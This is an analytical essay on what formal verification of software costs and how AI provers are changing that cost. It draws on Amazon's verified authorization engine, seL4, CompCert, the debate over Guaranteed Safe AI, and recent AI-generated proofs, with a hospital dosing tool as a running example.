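*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (2025), by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, describes the verified program that decides who may do what in the company's cloud. It does the job of `may_read` for more than 200 services, which call it over a billion times a second. Customers write policies, and the program allows a request if at least one policy allows it and none forbids it.

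After about a decade of running the old engine, the team was finding it increasingly hard to be sure that a change wouldn't disrupt some customer. Over four years they wrote a new one in Dafny, proved that it matched a specification, and translated it into Java. The new engine went live in early 2024 and makes decisions three times as fast, partly because the team could try an optimisation and prove that it didn't change any decisions.

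The program has only 2,751 lines. The specification, proofs and models of the Java libraries take up another 13,127, nearly five for each line of program. But a third of the effort went into building a compiler whose Java output colleagues could read, another third into testing, and the final third into specification, proof and programming combined.

The proofs were hard to maintain. Dafny relies on an automatic solver for much of the proving, and a harmless change elsewhere in the code can make the solver fail on something it proved the day before. At one stage most changes broke at least one proof, which delayed deployments by up to 14 days. In response, the team ran all the checks in one standard environment, flagged fragile proofs automatically and rewrote the worst of them in more explicit steps. In the module that handles text, the proofs grew from 300 lines to 1,100. Across the project,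 fragile proof obligations fell from 41 to 4. Donaldson suggests that AI agents could take over this kind of repair, since it is tedious and the goal is clear.

The specification also needed correcting. Early tests against the old engine found 13 differences. Later the team ran the new engine alongside the old one on live requests and found seven more mismatches, all caused by the specification rather than the proofs or tools. In one case, the team had left milliseconds out of dates to keep the proofs simple, and this occasionally changed a decision. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10<sup>15</sup> live requests.

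Wide use helped to check the specification as well as to justify the cost. The dosing tool, with forty hospitals each receiving a hundred dose suggestions a day, would need nearly 700 million years to collect that many cases. It also has no old engine that everyone agrees is right. If it uses a shared engine, however, it gets a specification that other people's traffic has already tested.

Within Amazon, the smallest service uses the same engine as the largest. Outside developers can use Cedar, an authorization language with its own engine. Cedar's developers prove properties of a model of the engine and then, according to *Cedar*, run millions of automated tests to check that the real engine agrees with the model. Chakarov and colleagues think this gives less assurance than their own method. Adopting a shared engine also takes some work because, as The Stack's *Cedar the access control building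 block that's perfectly timed for AI agents* notes, applications usually mix permission checks with the rest of their code. The dosing tool's developer would have to find every place where the tool displays a chart and add a call to the engine before it.

A specialised system inherits only what the shared part guarantees:

| Shared part | What the dosing tool inherits | What its developer must still establish |
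|---|---|---|
| Isolating kernel | Programs can't reach memory or channels they have no right to use | That each program has only the rights it needs |
| Authorization engine | Every decision follows from the policies | That the policies match the hospital's rules and the tool always asks |
| Verified serving software, which the Keystone project hopes to build | The model computes what its weights define | That a model with those weights gives good advice |

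None of these guarantees covers whether the AI chooses the right dose.

### Hard specifications

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software testing library, and likes formal verification. But in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds argues that researchers have claimed far too much for its use in AI safety. One reason is that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Researchers can simplify the problem by treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact, but then their conclusions don't apply to the real model.

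*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes getting around this mostly by checking the network's proposed actions instead of the network itself. This requires a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects; and a *verifier*, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. For the dosing tool, the world model might describe how blood levels of a drug depend on the dose and the patient's weight and kidney function. The specification might require the chance of a toxic level to stay below 1 in 100,000. The verifier would then approve a dose only if it could prove that the dose meets this limit.

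Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from level 0, which means having none, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. A dose ceiling would be at level 3, which covers hand-written rules about limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise. A specification that the system "suggests the right dose" would have to be at a much higher level. They also grade verifiers from 0 to 10, and count only levels 8 and above as giving strong guarantees. Ordinary testing reaches level 1 or 2.

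They expect their approach to be cheaper in the long run than testing, because developers must repeat thorough tests for every new AI system. Once good specifications and verification methods exist, checking another system against them should cost much less. The dosing tool's maker, for example, could switch to a better AI and keep the world model. Hospitals everywhere could also share that model, because a drug behaves much the same in patients at different hospitals.

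Hatfield-Dodds replies that this only moves the problem, since someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. The proposal itself suggests how much depends on that. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, a proof about *n* steps supports a confidence of at least

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

that the real system will meet the specification. If the dosing model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being wrong about any one suggestion, and the hospitals receive 4,000 suggestions a day, a flawless proof guarantees only a 67% chance of getting through the day without a violation. A better prover can't raise that number.

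Andrew Dickson made a similar case in a 2024 essay. Engineers verified software on the Perseverance lander before it went to Mars, but their guarantee covered only bugs in the program, and a faulty transistor could still have made the landing fail. Dickson accepts that AI will probably help prove theorems, but considers the earlier work of building the model and writing the specification harder, and sees much less evidence that AI will transform it.

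Some of the proposal's own examples support the critics. For translating a program from one language to another, Dalrymple and colleagues can specify that the new program should do the same as the old one, without certain security flaws. But their specification for a medical diagnosis system is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, with a model of the human body as the world model. That describes a doctor's goals too loosely for a proof checker to use. They acknowledge that specifications become harder to write as AI systems work in more open-ended settings.

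Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds about the weights, but says the proposal never depended on verifying large networks. Ammann also argues that the world model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. A model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees is useless for predicting the temperature but good enough to prove that nothing will boil. Likewise, the dosing model needn't predict anyone's exact blood level if it can give an upper limit that always holds.

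Such caution rules out some useful treatments. To screen out dangerous viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, but admits that this test would also reject some helpful gene therapies. A cautious dosing model would similarly block some high doses that patients need, and if it blocked too many, doctors would start overriding it.

In case the model turns out to be wrong, Ammann also proposes a monitor that compares the system's behaviour with the model's predictions and switches to a simpler backup when they diverge. With a suitable backup, the verifier only has to show that for the next couple of steps the backup could still recover, rather than that the AI will always act safely. This works well for machines that have a safe state to return to, but an infusion pump can't remove a drug it has already delivered.

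Hatfield-Dodds objected in the comments that supporters talk about narrow, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about powerful general AI when they argue that it is needed. The objection is fair, since Ammann says the approach suits problems such as running an electrical grid but not chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds also argued that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This argument is weaker. The guarantee holds only if the model is right, so it makes sense to keep checking the model.

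Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the paper, corrected critics' claims about DNA synthesis machines in the same discussion. Hatfield-Dodds had understood an earlier paper by Omohundro and Max Tegmark to require a proof that each DNA sequence is harmless to people, which would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro says they meant a machine that provably makes only what is on a list of sequences that a safety board has approved. Engineers can specify that today. The proof needs no biology because the board makes the biological judgments, much as whoever sets the dose ceiling makes the medical ones.

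Another reply to Dickson concerns how long proofs take. In the comments on the essay, one reader cited a proof that a chip divides numbers correctly, which took seven and a half hours of computing. A second reader pointed out that this computation is needed only once, and that a hundred teams could work on a hundred parts simultaneously, each assuming the others' guarantees hold. This is a good answer to the worry that proofs take too long, but Dickson mainly objects to the modelling. The chip proof could also rely on something unusual, a published standard that defines what division should return. Medical guidelines change, and each change to the specification would require a new proof.

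### The facts in dispute

How much cheaper proofs would help depends on proof's share of the total cost. At Amazon, the specification, proofs and programming together took a third of the effort, so free proofs alone would have left at least two-thirds of the work. The project was unusual because it had to replace a live system without customers noticing, so a new product might need less testing. Still, Kleppmann's prediction requires the other costs to fall too. Donaldson expects AI to make tools much cheaper to build, which would have helped with Amazon's compiler.

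People also disagree about whether AI can help write specifications. Kleppmann and Ammann expect it to translate between formal and ordinary language, or to find cases where a draft gives surprising results. Dickson doubts that this will go far enough. The Amazon team had documentation and a working engine to copy, and still had to correct the specification repeatedly. If AI can get a specification right with nothing to copy, Dickson's objection will be much weaker.

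The value of verifying shared components depends on how much of the harm passes through them. If the hospitals mainly fear leaked charts, a verified kernel and authorization engine could prevent much of the harm, and the dosing tool's small number of users would hardly matter. Those components would help very little if the main fear is wrong doses.

The hard-specification argument may even reverse the prediction that popular systems get proofs first. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that safety can often be defined for the specific context of a single-task system, while a general-purpose assistant may need a broad definition of harm. Pharmacists can list maximum doses and dangerous drug combinations, but nobody can list everything that an assistant shouldn't do with four million people's mail. The assistant's maker could easily afford a proof of its access control, but the forty hospitals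 might be able to state and prove more about their AI's decisions than the maker could about the assistant's.

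## How proof effort grows with a system's size and changes

The best evidence on what a proof costs comes from seL4 and CompCert. People wrote both proofs by hand and finished the main parts in 2009, long before AI models could help. Members of the seL4 team have since quoted totals from 11 to 25 person-years and costs from $350 to $700 per line. Most of these figures are more consistent than they look because they measure different things.

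### What seL4 cost

When the team finished its first proof, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C. *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built the kernel, gives the verified part as 7,500 lines, because the proof leaves out the code that starts the machine. The proof took about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or 3,500 printed pages. Gernot Heiser, who led the group, notes in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on his blog microkerneldude, that people wrote 165,000 of those lines and a program generated the rest.

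Building the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. Most of this went into a prototype in the programming language Haskell, which the team rewrote in C with about two months of work. Verification took about 20 more person-years, including the nine for reusable tools and about half a person-year for writing specifications. The team spent eight person-years proving that the prototype's design met the specification and three proving that the C code matched the design. The design proof took so much effort because it contained nearly all of the invariants.

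Most of the published totals are sums of these parts:

| Person-years | What the total covers |
|---|---|
| 11 | Proofs about this kernel |
| 12 | The same work, probably with the specifications added |
| 20 | All of that plus the general tools and libraries |
| 23 | All of that plus building the kernel |
| 25 | The whole project, including exploratory work |

Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* gives both the 12 and the 25 person-year figures, and the larger one includes some models that the team later abandoned. Trustworthy Systems also gives 25 but describes it as design, implementation and verification together, so the two accounts don't quite match. Toby Murray (2015), another member of the team, told the seL4 mailing list to rely on the team's 2014 accounting, which gives the 11, 20 and 23. Members were discussing an article that claimed verified software costs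 25 times as much as software written with no testing or quality control. Murray said the writer had probably compared the 25 person-years with the one person-year that a rough kernel might take.

The cost per line depends on which work is included and the price of labour. Klein gets $700 by counting all 25 person-years and a little under $350 by counting only the 12. *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014), a paper that the defence contractor General Dynamics wrote with the research group, gives $362 for nearly 23 person-years, including work on the tools and the kernel itself. This is close to Klein's lower figure only because the later calculation uses a lower price for labour. For 8,700 lines, the figures imply about $240,000 per person-year in Klein's calculation and about $140,000 in the later one. At the later price, the 11 person-years of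 kernel proof cost only about $175 per line.

In *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, 2016), Heiser puts the cost at "less than $400" per line and says this excludes the one-off tools. He is probably mistaken about the exclusion, because the $362 figure includes them. Later proofs that the kernel enforces security properties added $78 per line.

#### Compared with certification and ordinary software

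The seL4 team compared its costs with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line of code for EAL6, the second-highest level of the Common Criteria. The first paper on seL4 gave this figure as $10,000, which the team later corrected as a typing error. At $1,000 per line, a certified kernel of seL4's size would have cost about $8.7 million, not $87 million. The team built and verified seL4 for about $3.1 million.

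The proof is still much cheaper, but the comparison is rough. The $1,000 figure may come from a single company, Green Hills, which Heiser says estimated the full cost of its own high-assurance microkernel at about that much. Klein concedes that Common Criteria evaluations mostly look at security rather than at everything the code should do, and that verification is only one part of certification. But he argues that verification is the most expensive part, and that full correctness is at least as hard to prove as a security property. Even so, the seL4 figure doesn't include evaluation by an outside authority, which a vendor who needed a certificate would have to pay for.

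Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, estimate that the verified kernel cost about five times as much as good conventional engineering. In a 2016 post, Heiser estimates two to three times the cost of Pistachio, a similar but unverified kernel. His figure is lower largely because it leaves out the tools.

The seL4 team expected a second kernel to be much cheaper. Trustworthy Systems guesses less than 10 person-years in total, and the 2014 accounting gives 8, including 2 to build the kernel. Potts and colleagues expect the cost per line to fall by about half, to $200. These are guesses by people who wanted others to adopt the method. In 2025, however, Heiser wrote that every supposedly similar but simpler kernel had given up some generality or performance, and that he did not expect anyone to verify a real equivalent of seL4 for significantly less any time soon.

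### Why CompCert was cheaper

*A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) describes the larger part of CompCert, which translates a simple intermediate language into assembly code for PowerPC processors. This part took about two person-years to write and verify, and 37,000 lines of Rocq. About 14% of those lines (5,000) are the compiler itself. Another 10% are specifications, mostly definitions of what programs mean in each language, and most of the rest are lemmas and their proofs. These figures exclude the front end, which translates C into the intermediate language. Donaldson's count for CompCert adds up to 42,000 lines, so at the same pace the whole compiler would have taken between two and three person-years.

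This took less than a third as much effort per line of program as the seL4 proof, but Leroy wasn't writing proofs much faster. The back end grew by about 18,000 lines of Rocq per person-year, while the seL4 team wrote about 15,000 lines of Isabelle. Lines in different proof assistants aren't really comparable, but most of the difference in effort seems to have come from Leroy having less to prove.

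One reason is that Leroy wrote most of the compiler in Rocq's own language, which the proof assistant can reason about directly and then translate into an ordinary program. The seL4 team had to model C first. The specification was also short for such a complicated program, since it says that the compiled code must behave as the source code does.

It can be hard to prove directly that compiled code never does anything the source program wouldn't do. Leroy proved the easier converse, that the compiled code does everything a correct source program does. This is enough because the compiled code can behave in only one way given the same inputs, so it can't also do something else.

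Some difficult code needed no proof at all. Deciding which variables should share a processor register is a hard problem, so CompCert leaves it to an unverified program and checks the answer with a verified one. If the check fails, the compiler reports an error. The theorem allows this, since it promises only that any code the compiler does produce is correct. (A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it too.)

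Leroy also kept the steps of compilation small. An early version of CompCert assigned registers, moved the leftover variables to memory and enforced the rules for calling functions in a single pass. Splitting this pass in two made the proofs simpler overall. In Leroy's experience, combining passes makes the proofs more than proportionally harder.

A permission checker like `may_read` shares some of these advantages. It takes inputs, returns an answer and changes nothing else, so its proof should be more like the proof of a CompCert pass than the proof of a kernel.

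### From the size of a specification to the size of a bill

*Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014) used the seL4 records to look for a way to predict effort. It compared the person-weeks spent on each of six proofs and three specifications with its final length. A straight line fits well, with an R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) of 0.91. A second comparison, between the effort behind 24 individual contributions and the number of lines changed, gave an R² of 0.93. Twice as much proof took roughly twice as much work. However, the two lines have quite different slopes, and all the data come from one group using one proof assistant, so another team's rate could be very different.

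In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Shankar estimates that one person could verify 1,500 to 3,000 lines of code a year, based on seL4's rate of three to four weeks per 1,000 lines of proof and an assumed 5 to 10 lines of proof per line of code. seL4 needed about 20 lines of proof per line of code, and its team verified closer to 800 lines of code per person-year. Shankar trusts the underlying numbers only to within a factor of ten.

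Project managers need a way to estimate how long a proof will be before it is written. In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) tested the size of the statement to be proved as a predictor. They analysed 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of proof, from four parts of the seL4 work and two other Isabelle projects. Matichuk (2018) gives the method in detail in *Automation for Proof Engineering*. The size of a statement is the number of distinct definitions it depends on, directly or through other definitions. The size of its proof is the number of lines in it, including the proofs of all the lemmas it relies on from the same project.

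In all six projects, proof size grew roughly with the square of statement size, probably because every part of a kernel can affect every other part. If a kernel has ten operations and ten invariants, someone must prove that each operation preserves each invariant, which takes 100 proofs. A kernel with twenty of each takes 400.

The fit was uneven at first, with R² between 0.15 and 0.85. Some lemmas mention large definitions that don't matter to their proofs. For example, proving that a property either holds or doesn't hold takes one step, even if the property rests on 300 definitions, because the claim is true of any property. When Matichuk and colleagues ignored the definitions that a proof never used, R² rose to between 0.73 and 0.94.

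This better measure requires the finished proof, so it can't be used to forecast one. Klein and colleagues respond that an engineer could discard obviously irrelevant definitions in advance, which is plausible but would need testing. The 15,018 lemmas are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. They aren't independent observations, because one long proof adds to the size of every lemma that relies on it.

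In *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues repeated the analysis on all 215 entries in a public library of Isabelle proofs. A quadratic curve fit about 50 entries well, with R² above 0.7. About half of the entries fit poorly or had too little data. The best fits were mostly software proofs, so the pattern may well hold for programs in general. But even among the best fits, some curves were about 300 times as steep as others. One project's proof effort is therefore a poor guide to another's, even if both follow a quadratic curve.

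Heiser compares whole systems, which is closer to what a buyer wants to know. The first three columns of figures below are in thousands of lines, and the last divides the proof by the square of the specification:

| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof per line of code | Proof ÷ specification² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 6.9 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 48 |
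| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

seL4 needed three times as much proof per line of code as SeKVM, which is the usual measure, but slightly less relative to the square of its specification's size. Ironclad's figure is low because its tool finds much of the proof automatically, but CertiKOS's is far above the others for no obvious reason. A handful of systems is too few to establish a general law, as Heiser also warns.

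Heiser's main complaint is that the proof-to-code ratio doesn't measure how much was proved. Proving that `may_read` never admits a suspended user takes one step, while proving the full specification requires the loop invariant. The code is the same in both cases, so a low ratio may just mean a weak specification.

If effort is proportional to the length of the proof, and proof length to the square of the specification's size, then effort also grows with the square of the specification's size. Klein and colleagues draw this conclusion cautiously, because the quadratic result concerns individual lemmas and not whole systems. They also report that the specification of each seL4 system call grows in proportion to the C code that implements the call. By that reasoning, twice as much code of the same kind would take about four times as much work to verify.

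### When splitting a system saves work

Suppose the dosing tool's software has a specification of size 10 and costs $4 million to verify as a single piece. By the quadratic rule, ten independent modules of size 1 would cost $40,000 each to verify, or $400,000 in total.

Real modules aren't independent. Each one has to specify what it expects from the others and what it promises them. If a specification of size *S* is split into *k* equal modules, and these interfaces add *i* to each, the total cost is

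$$E = c\,k\left(\frac{S}{k} + i\right)^2$$

where *c* is the $40,000. With *i* at 0.5, the ten modules cost $900,000, still less than a quarter of the original price. With *i* at a little over 2, they cost $4 million and the saving is gone. Someone must also prove that the modules together do what the whole system should do, which the formula leaves out. So splitting saves a lot only if each module needs to know very little about the others.

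The interfaces also have to stay the same. If a developer changes the inside of one module but keeps its interface, redoing that module's proof costs at most $90,000. Changing an interface that all ten modules use could cost as much as $900,000 in new proofs.

seL4 couldn't be split this way. Heiser jokingly defines a microkernel as "the black gunk that's left when you pull all the easy bits out". Almost everything in it is connected to everything else. Klein expects applications, and the parts of an operating system outside the kernel, to be much better candidates.

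A little evidence for this comes from BilbyFS, a file system by the same group. They wrote it in Cogent, a language whose compiler produces C code along with a proof that the C is correct. Verifying two of its functions took 0.6 person-years per 1,000 lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. Heiser credits both the language and the more modular design. But the two functions total only 500 lines, and small programs should take less effort per line anyway if effort grows with the square of size.

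Developers can reduce proof effort further by using the kernel to confine unverified code, as with the infusion pump. Klein describes a device that connects a user to either of two secret networks without letting information pass between them. It runs several copies of Linux, each with around a million lines of code. Apart from the kernel, the only part that has to be trusted while the device runs is a manager with about 2,000 lines.

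### When the system changes

The doubts about re-verifying modified programs that Donaldson quotes come from a 1979 paper by Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, a famous attack on program verification as a whole. The three argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, discuss it and use the result, and that nobody would do this for the long and tedious proof of a program.

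They were right that people wouldn't read such proofs. According to Klein, nobody on the team could keep the whole seL4 proof in their head, and it was much too large to check by hand. With a proof assistant, nobody needs to do either, because the software checks the proof.

On modified programs, the seL4 team's experience is more mixed:

| Change to seL4 | Extent of the change | Effort to re-verify |
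|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About a day's programming | 2–3 days |
| System call that combines existing ones | A day's design and programming | About a week |
| New scheduling method | Small edits to almost all code that uses the scheduler | 9 person-months |
| Single-use permission to reply to a message | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the prototype changed and 37% added | 1.5–2 person-years |

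The permission to reply shows why a small edit can require so much proof work. In seL4, creating or deleting a permission is safe only under many conditions, and the kernel had done both in a few carefully controlled places. With the new feature, the kernel created a permission whenever one program called another and deleted it after one use. This broke several invariants, and the team had to revise them and prove them again for the whole kernel.

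DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis were therefore too pessimistic, since even the largest change in the table took only about a third of the effort the team had already put into verification. But they were right that a small change to a program needn't mean a small change to its proof. For example, re-verifying the kernel after adding the permission to reply took 17% of the original proof effort.

Person-years don't capture the full burden of verification, because developers also avoid changes that would take a lot of work to verify. By 2014, the verified code for passing short messages between programs took 227 processor cycles, while the team's fastest unverified version took 188. The team saw no reason in principle it couldn't verify the faster version, but the gains were small and each new processor needed different optimisations.

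The proof also saves some work. Fixing bugs is one of the most common reasons to change a program, and developers rarely have to do it in verified code. Potts and colleagues add that rerunning the proof immediately shows whether a change has broken a guarantee, while conventional certification requires expensive re-validation after every change. For products that need certification, the cost of repairing a proof should therefore be compared with the cost of recertifying the system. For most software, the alternative is to rerun the tests, which is nearly free.

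### How much of the cost recurred

A slide in *Proof Engineering* (Klein, Matichuk and colleagues, 2015) reads "Verification is fast, maintenance is forever." The seL4 proofs grew from 200,000 lines in 2009 to about 500,000 in 2015, and later to more than 600,000. But much of this growth came from proving new things. The security proofs took about four person-years, including about 20 months spent revising the kernel's scheduler and specification and updating the existing proofs to match.

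Some of the original effort probably went into maintenance too. The two changes in the table that took the most work came before the team had finished the first full proof, so they seem to account for 2.5 to 3 of its 11 person-years. The other 8 or so went into proving things about the kernel for the first time. A further 9 person-years went into tools, a fixed cost that other projects could share. "High fixed cost" is therefore a good description of the first proof of seL4, since perhaps an eighth of the 20 person-years went into repairs.

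A product that changes quickly would need repeated proof repairs. If a developer made one change a year as disruptive as the permission to reply, the repairs would cost as much as the kernel's original proof after 11 years. With four such changes a year, they would reach that cost in less than three. These recurring costs worsen the disadvantage of niche systems, because forty hospitals would have to share the same repair bill as the assistant's four million users.

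The quadratic relationship helps them, however, because a specialised system can be small. Suppose the guard that blocks excessive doses has a specification a tenth as long as seL4's. The kernel's 11 person-years cost about $1.5 million at the 2014 price of labour, so the guard's proof would cost a hundredth of that, or $15,000. This estimate is probably too low, since some of the work doesn't shrink with the specification. In Heiser's comparison, one system with a specification of only 600 lines needed about six times as much proof as would be expected from larger systems verified with similar tools. Even at six times the price, each of the forty hospitals would pay only about $2,300 for the guard's first proof.

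## How far AI provers have cut the cost

Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification company, on the 239 no-crash proofs it announced in October 2026. EconoTimes reports that the proofs took a few weeks. Comparing that directly with seL4's 20 person-years would exaggerate the progress, because seL4's proof covers everything the kernel is supposed to do, while the new proofs establish much less about the 123 libraries.

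### Turning tests into theorems

Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the targets came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source software. Each library there has one or more entry points, which are short programs that pass arbitrary bytes to the library. An entry point for hospital software might look like this:

```
def fuzz_chart(data):
    chart = parse_chart(data)
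    if chart is not None:
        assert parse_chart(write_chart(chart)) == chart
```

A fuzzer reports any input it tries that makes the program fail. Anthropic and Theorem turned the same expectation into a theorem about every input up to a fixed size:

$$\forall\, x:\quad |x| < 64\ \text{MB} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the program exits normally on } x$$

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could get through them.

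Exiting normally means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion. The last line of `fuzz_chart` is an assertion, so a proof about the function would also show that saving and reloading a chart never changes it. Without that line, the proof would show only that the code doesn't crash. The value of each of the 239 proofs therefore depends on how demanding the existing test was, and whoever wrote that test probably wasn't thinking about proving it.

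The modelled computer has a RISC-V processor and a fixed memory budget, and it runs one thread at a time. The theorem doesn't cover bugs that appear only when two threads interfere with each other, or bugs in functions that no entry point calls.

Claude wrote about 180 million lines of Rocq. Keles credits the project with a billion lines, which may include discarded drafts. If so, Claude wrote more than five lines for each one it kept. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a binary with 18,000 RISC-V instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The seL4 proof has fewer lines per instruction, since it has about 20 for each line of C, and a line of C usually compiles to several instructions.

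Nobody would choose to write such proofs by hand, but working on compiled code has advantages. The security firm Zellic is also verifying compiled code, for x86 processors, and *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) explains why. Unlike the first seL4 proof, a proof about compiled code doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. The same method also works for any programming language, and a model of the processor can be smaller than a model of the language. When people wrote the proofs, they often accepted more assumptions to keep the proofs short. With an AI prover, it makes sense to accept longer proofs in order to make fewer assumptions.

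According to OpenNET, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Where Claude had to change the code, the theorem applies only to the changed version, so anyone still running the old one gets no guarantee from it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* advises funders to have concrete plans for getting verified code adopted.

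A smaller result goes well beyond showing that code doesn't crash. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib implementation follows the format's published standard, which supplied most of the specification. This is much closer to what the seL4 team proved about their kernel.

### Why popular libraries came first

Google admits a project to OSS-Fuzz if it has a significant user base or is critical to the world's computing infrastructure. Anthropic and Theorem took their targets from OSS-Fuzz, so they were almost certain to choose widely used software. The other large project of the autumn verified the protocol code of Signal, which also has a huge number of users. Leip likewise says that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used.

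This supports the prediction that widely used software is more likely to be verified, though for a somewhat different reason than the break-even count implies. The researchers chose popular libraries such as libexpat because these came with hundreds of ready-made fuzz tests that could serve as specifications, not because anyone had divided the cost of a proof by the number of users. A dosing tool used in forty hospitals probably has no such tests, so it would not have been on the list.

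That is a fairly small obstacle. A programmer can write something like `fuzz_chart` in an afternoon, which gives the dosing tool as much of a specification as libexpat has. The tool might also use libexpat to read charts from other hospitals, and so benefit from the existing work. If specialised software still has no proofs of this kind in a few years, it will probably be because nobody asked for them.

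### What a proof costs in tokens

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a starting point for a rough estimate of the computing cost. SiliconANGLE reports that several dozen agents produced 6 billion tokens of output while working on it. The finished proof has 13 million lines, so the agents produced about 460 tokens per line. This is far more than a line contains, because the count includes much of the work that led to it.

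The 239 proofs average about 750,000 lines each. The table shows what one would cost at two assumed prices, $10 and $50 per million output tokens, which are meant to cover a mid-range model and an expensive one:

| Output tokens per finished line | One proof at $10 per million | One proof at $50 per million | All 239 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $400 | $1,900 | $90,000–$450,000 |
| 460, as for Fermat | $3,500 | $17,000 | $0.8–4.1 million |
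| 2,000 | $15,000 | $75,000 | $3.6–18 million |

The Fermat rate may be too high for this work. Proofs about machine code are repetitive, and if scripts generated many of the lines, the top row of the table would be closer to the true cost. But the table leaves out input tokens, which can add a lot to the cost when an agent keeps rereading its files. The estimate is accurate to within a factor of ten at best. Even so, a typical proof probably cost between the price of a laptop and that of a new car, while paying specialists to write 750,000 lines by hand would cost millions of dollars.

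The cost of a task can fall even when token prices don't. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September 2026 at the same price per token as Sonnet 5 and said it cost up to 30% less per task. In *Claude Sonnet 5.5 の「最大30%安い」は、手順のある仕事でだけ再現した*, suwa_nobu reproduced the saving only on work with set steps. Even a 30% saving is small compared with the spread in the table.

Failed attempts matter more. Anthropic's first attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem failed, and the second succeeded after Claude got access to Prove2Me, an open-source tool that helps agents to choose their next step. If each attempt costs *a* and succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the expected cost of a finished proof is

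$$\frac{a}{p}$$

At $3,500 per attempt and a one-in-four chance of success, a proof costs $14,000 on average. Anthropic and Theorem also failed on some of their targets, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications of those that Claude couldn't prove. A project with hundreds of targets can absorb such failures and report the successes. The dosing tool's developer needs one particular proof, and might pay for ten attempts without getting it. A specialised developer therefore risks paying more than the average price, unless a larger company offers proofs at a fixed price and takes on that risk.

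### Comparisons with human labour

The fairest way to measure the time saved is to compare how long the same theorem takes to prove with and without AI. According to slides from Lean (2026), Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used AI to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. A borrow checker rejects programs that could misuse references to data. The work took 27 working days and 39,000 lines of Lean. Without AI, it would have taken an estimated five to six months, about four times as long.

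Claude repaired broken proofs, copied existing patterns and handled routine cases. Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies, and reasoning about calls between functions took two days. At about $240,000 per person-year, a rate derived from Klein's figures for seL4, the saving would be roughly $80,000 before token costs.

Theorem's *lf-lean* claims a much larger gain. The company had AI models translate all 1,276 statements in a programming textbook from Rocq to Lean and prove that each translation was faithful. The models managed 1,237 without help. Of the remaining 39, six were very hard and blocked the other 33. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the models finished the rest. Theorem estimates that the whole job would have taken people 2.75 years, a speed-up of over 350 times.

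Both baselines are guesses at how long work that nobody did would have taken, and the second is weaker. Theorem reports a median rate of 2,558 verified lines per person-year across landmark projects such as seL4 and CompCert. At that rate, the textbook's 6,000 lines of statements would take about 2.3 years, close to the 2.5 years that the company allows for verification. But a textbook exercise should be faster to verify than a kernel. The 15 hours also exclude the time spent building the tool that generated the specifications.

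The difference between 4 and 350 probably has more to do with the tasks than with the models. Sergey was working out both what to prove and how to prove it, while the textbook project determined what to prove automatically and needed only the proofs, 1,276 of them and all fairly small. The dosing tool's developer would be more like Sergey, at least for any property that concerns doses.

### What benchmarks leave out

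Benchmarks give larger samples, but they usually begin after some of the hardest work is over.

Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, tested whether models could write a program in Lean for each of 423 specifications and prove that it met the specification. GPT-5.4, with up to 50 calls per problem and a tool for searching Lean's mathematical library, succeeded on 95%. The benchmark supplies every specification, so this result doesn't measure whether models can write good ones. Splitting the work among several subagents solved more of the moderately difficult problems with fewer tokens, but a single agent working without interruption did better on the hardest ones. Yao concludes that the field needs harder benchmarks drawn from modern code.

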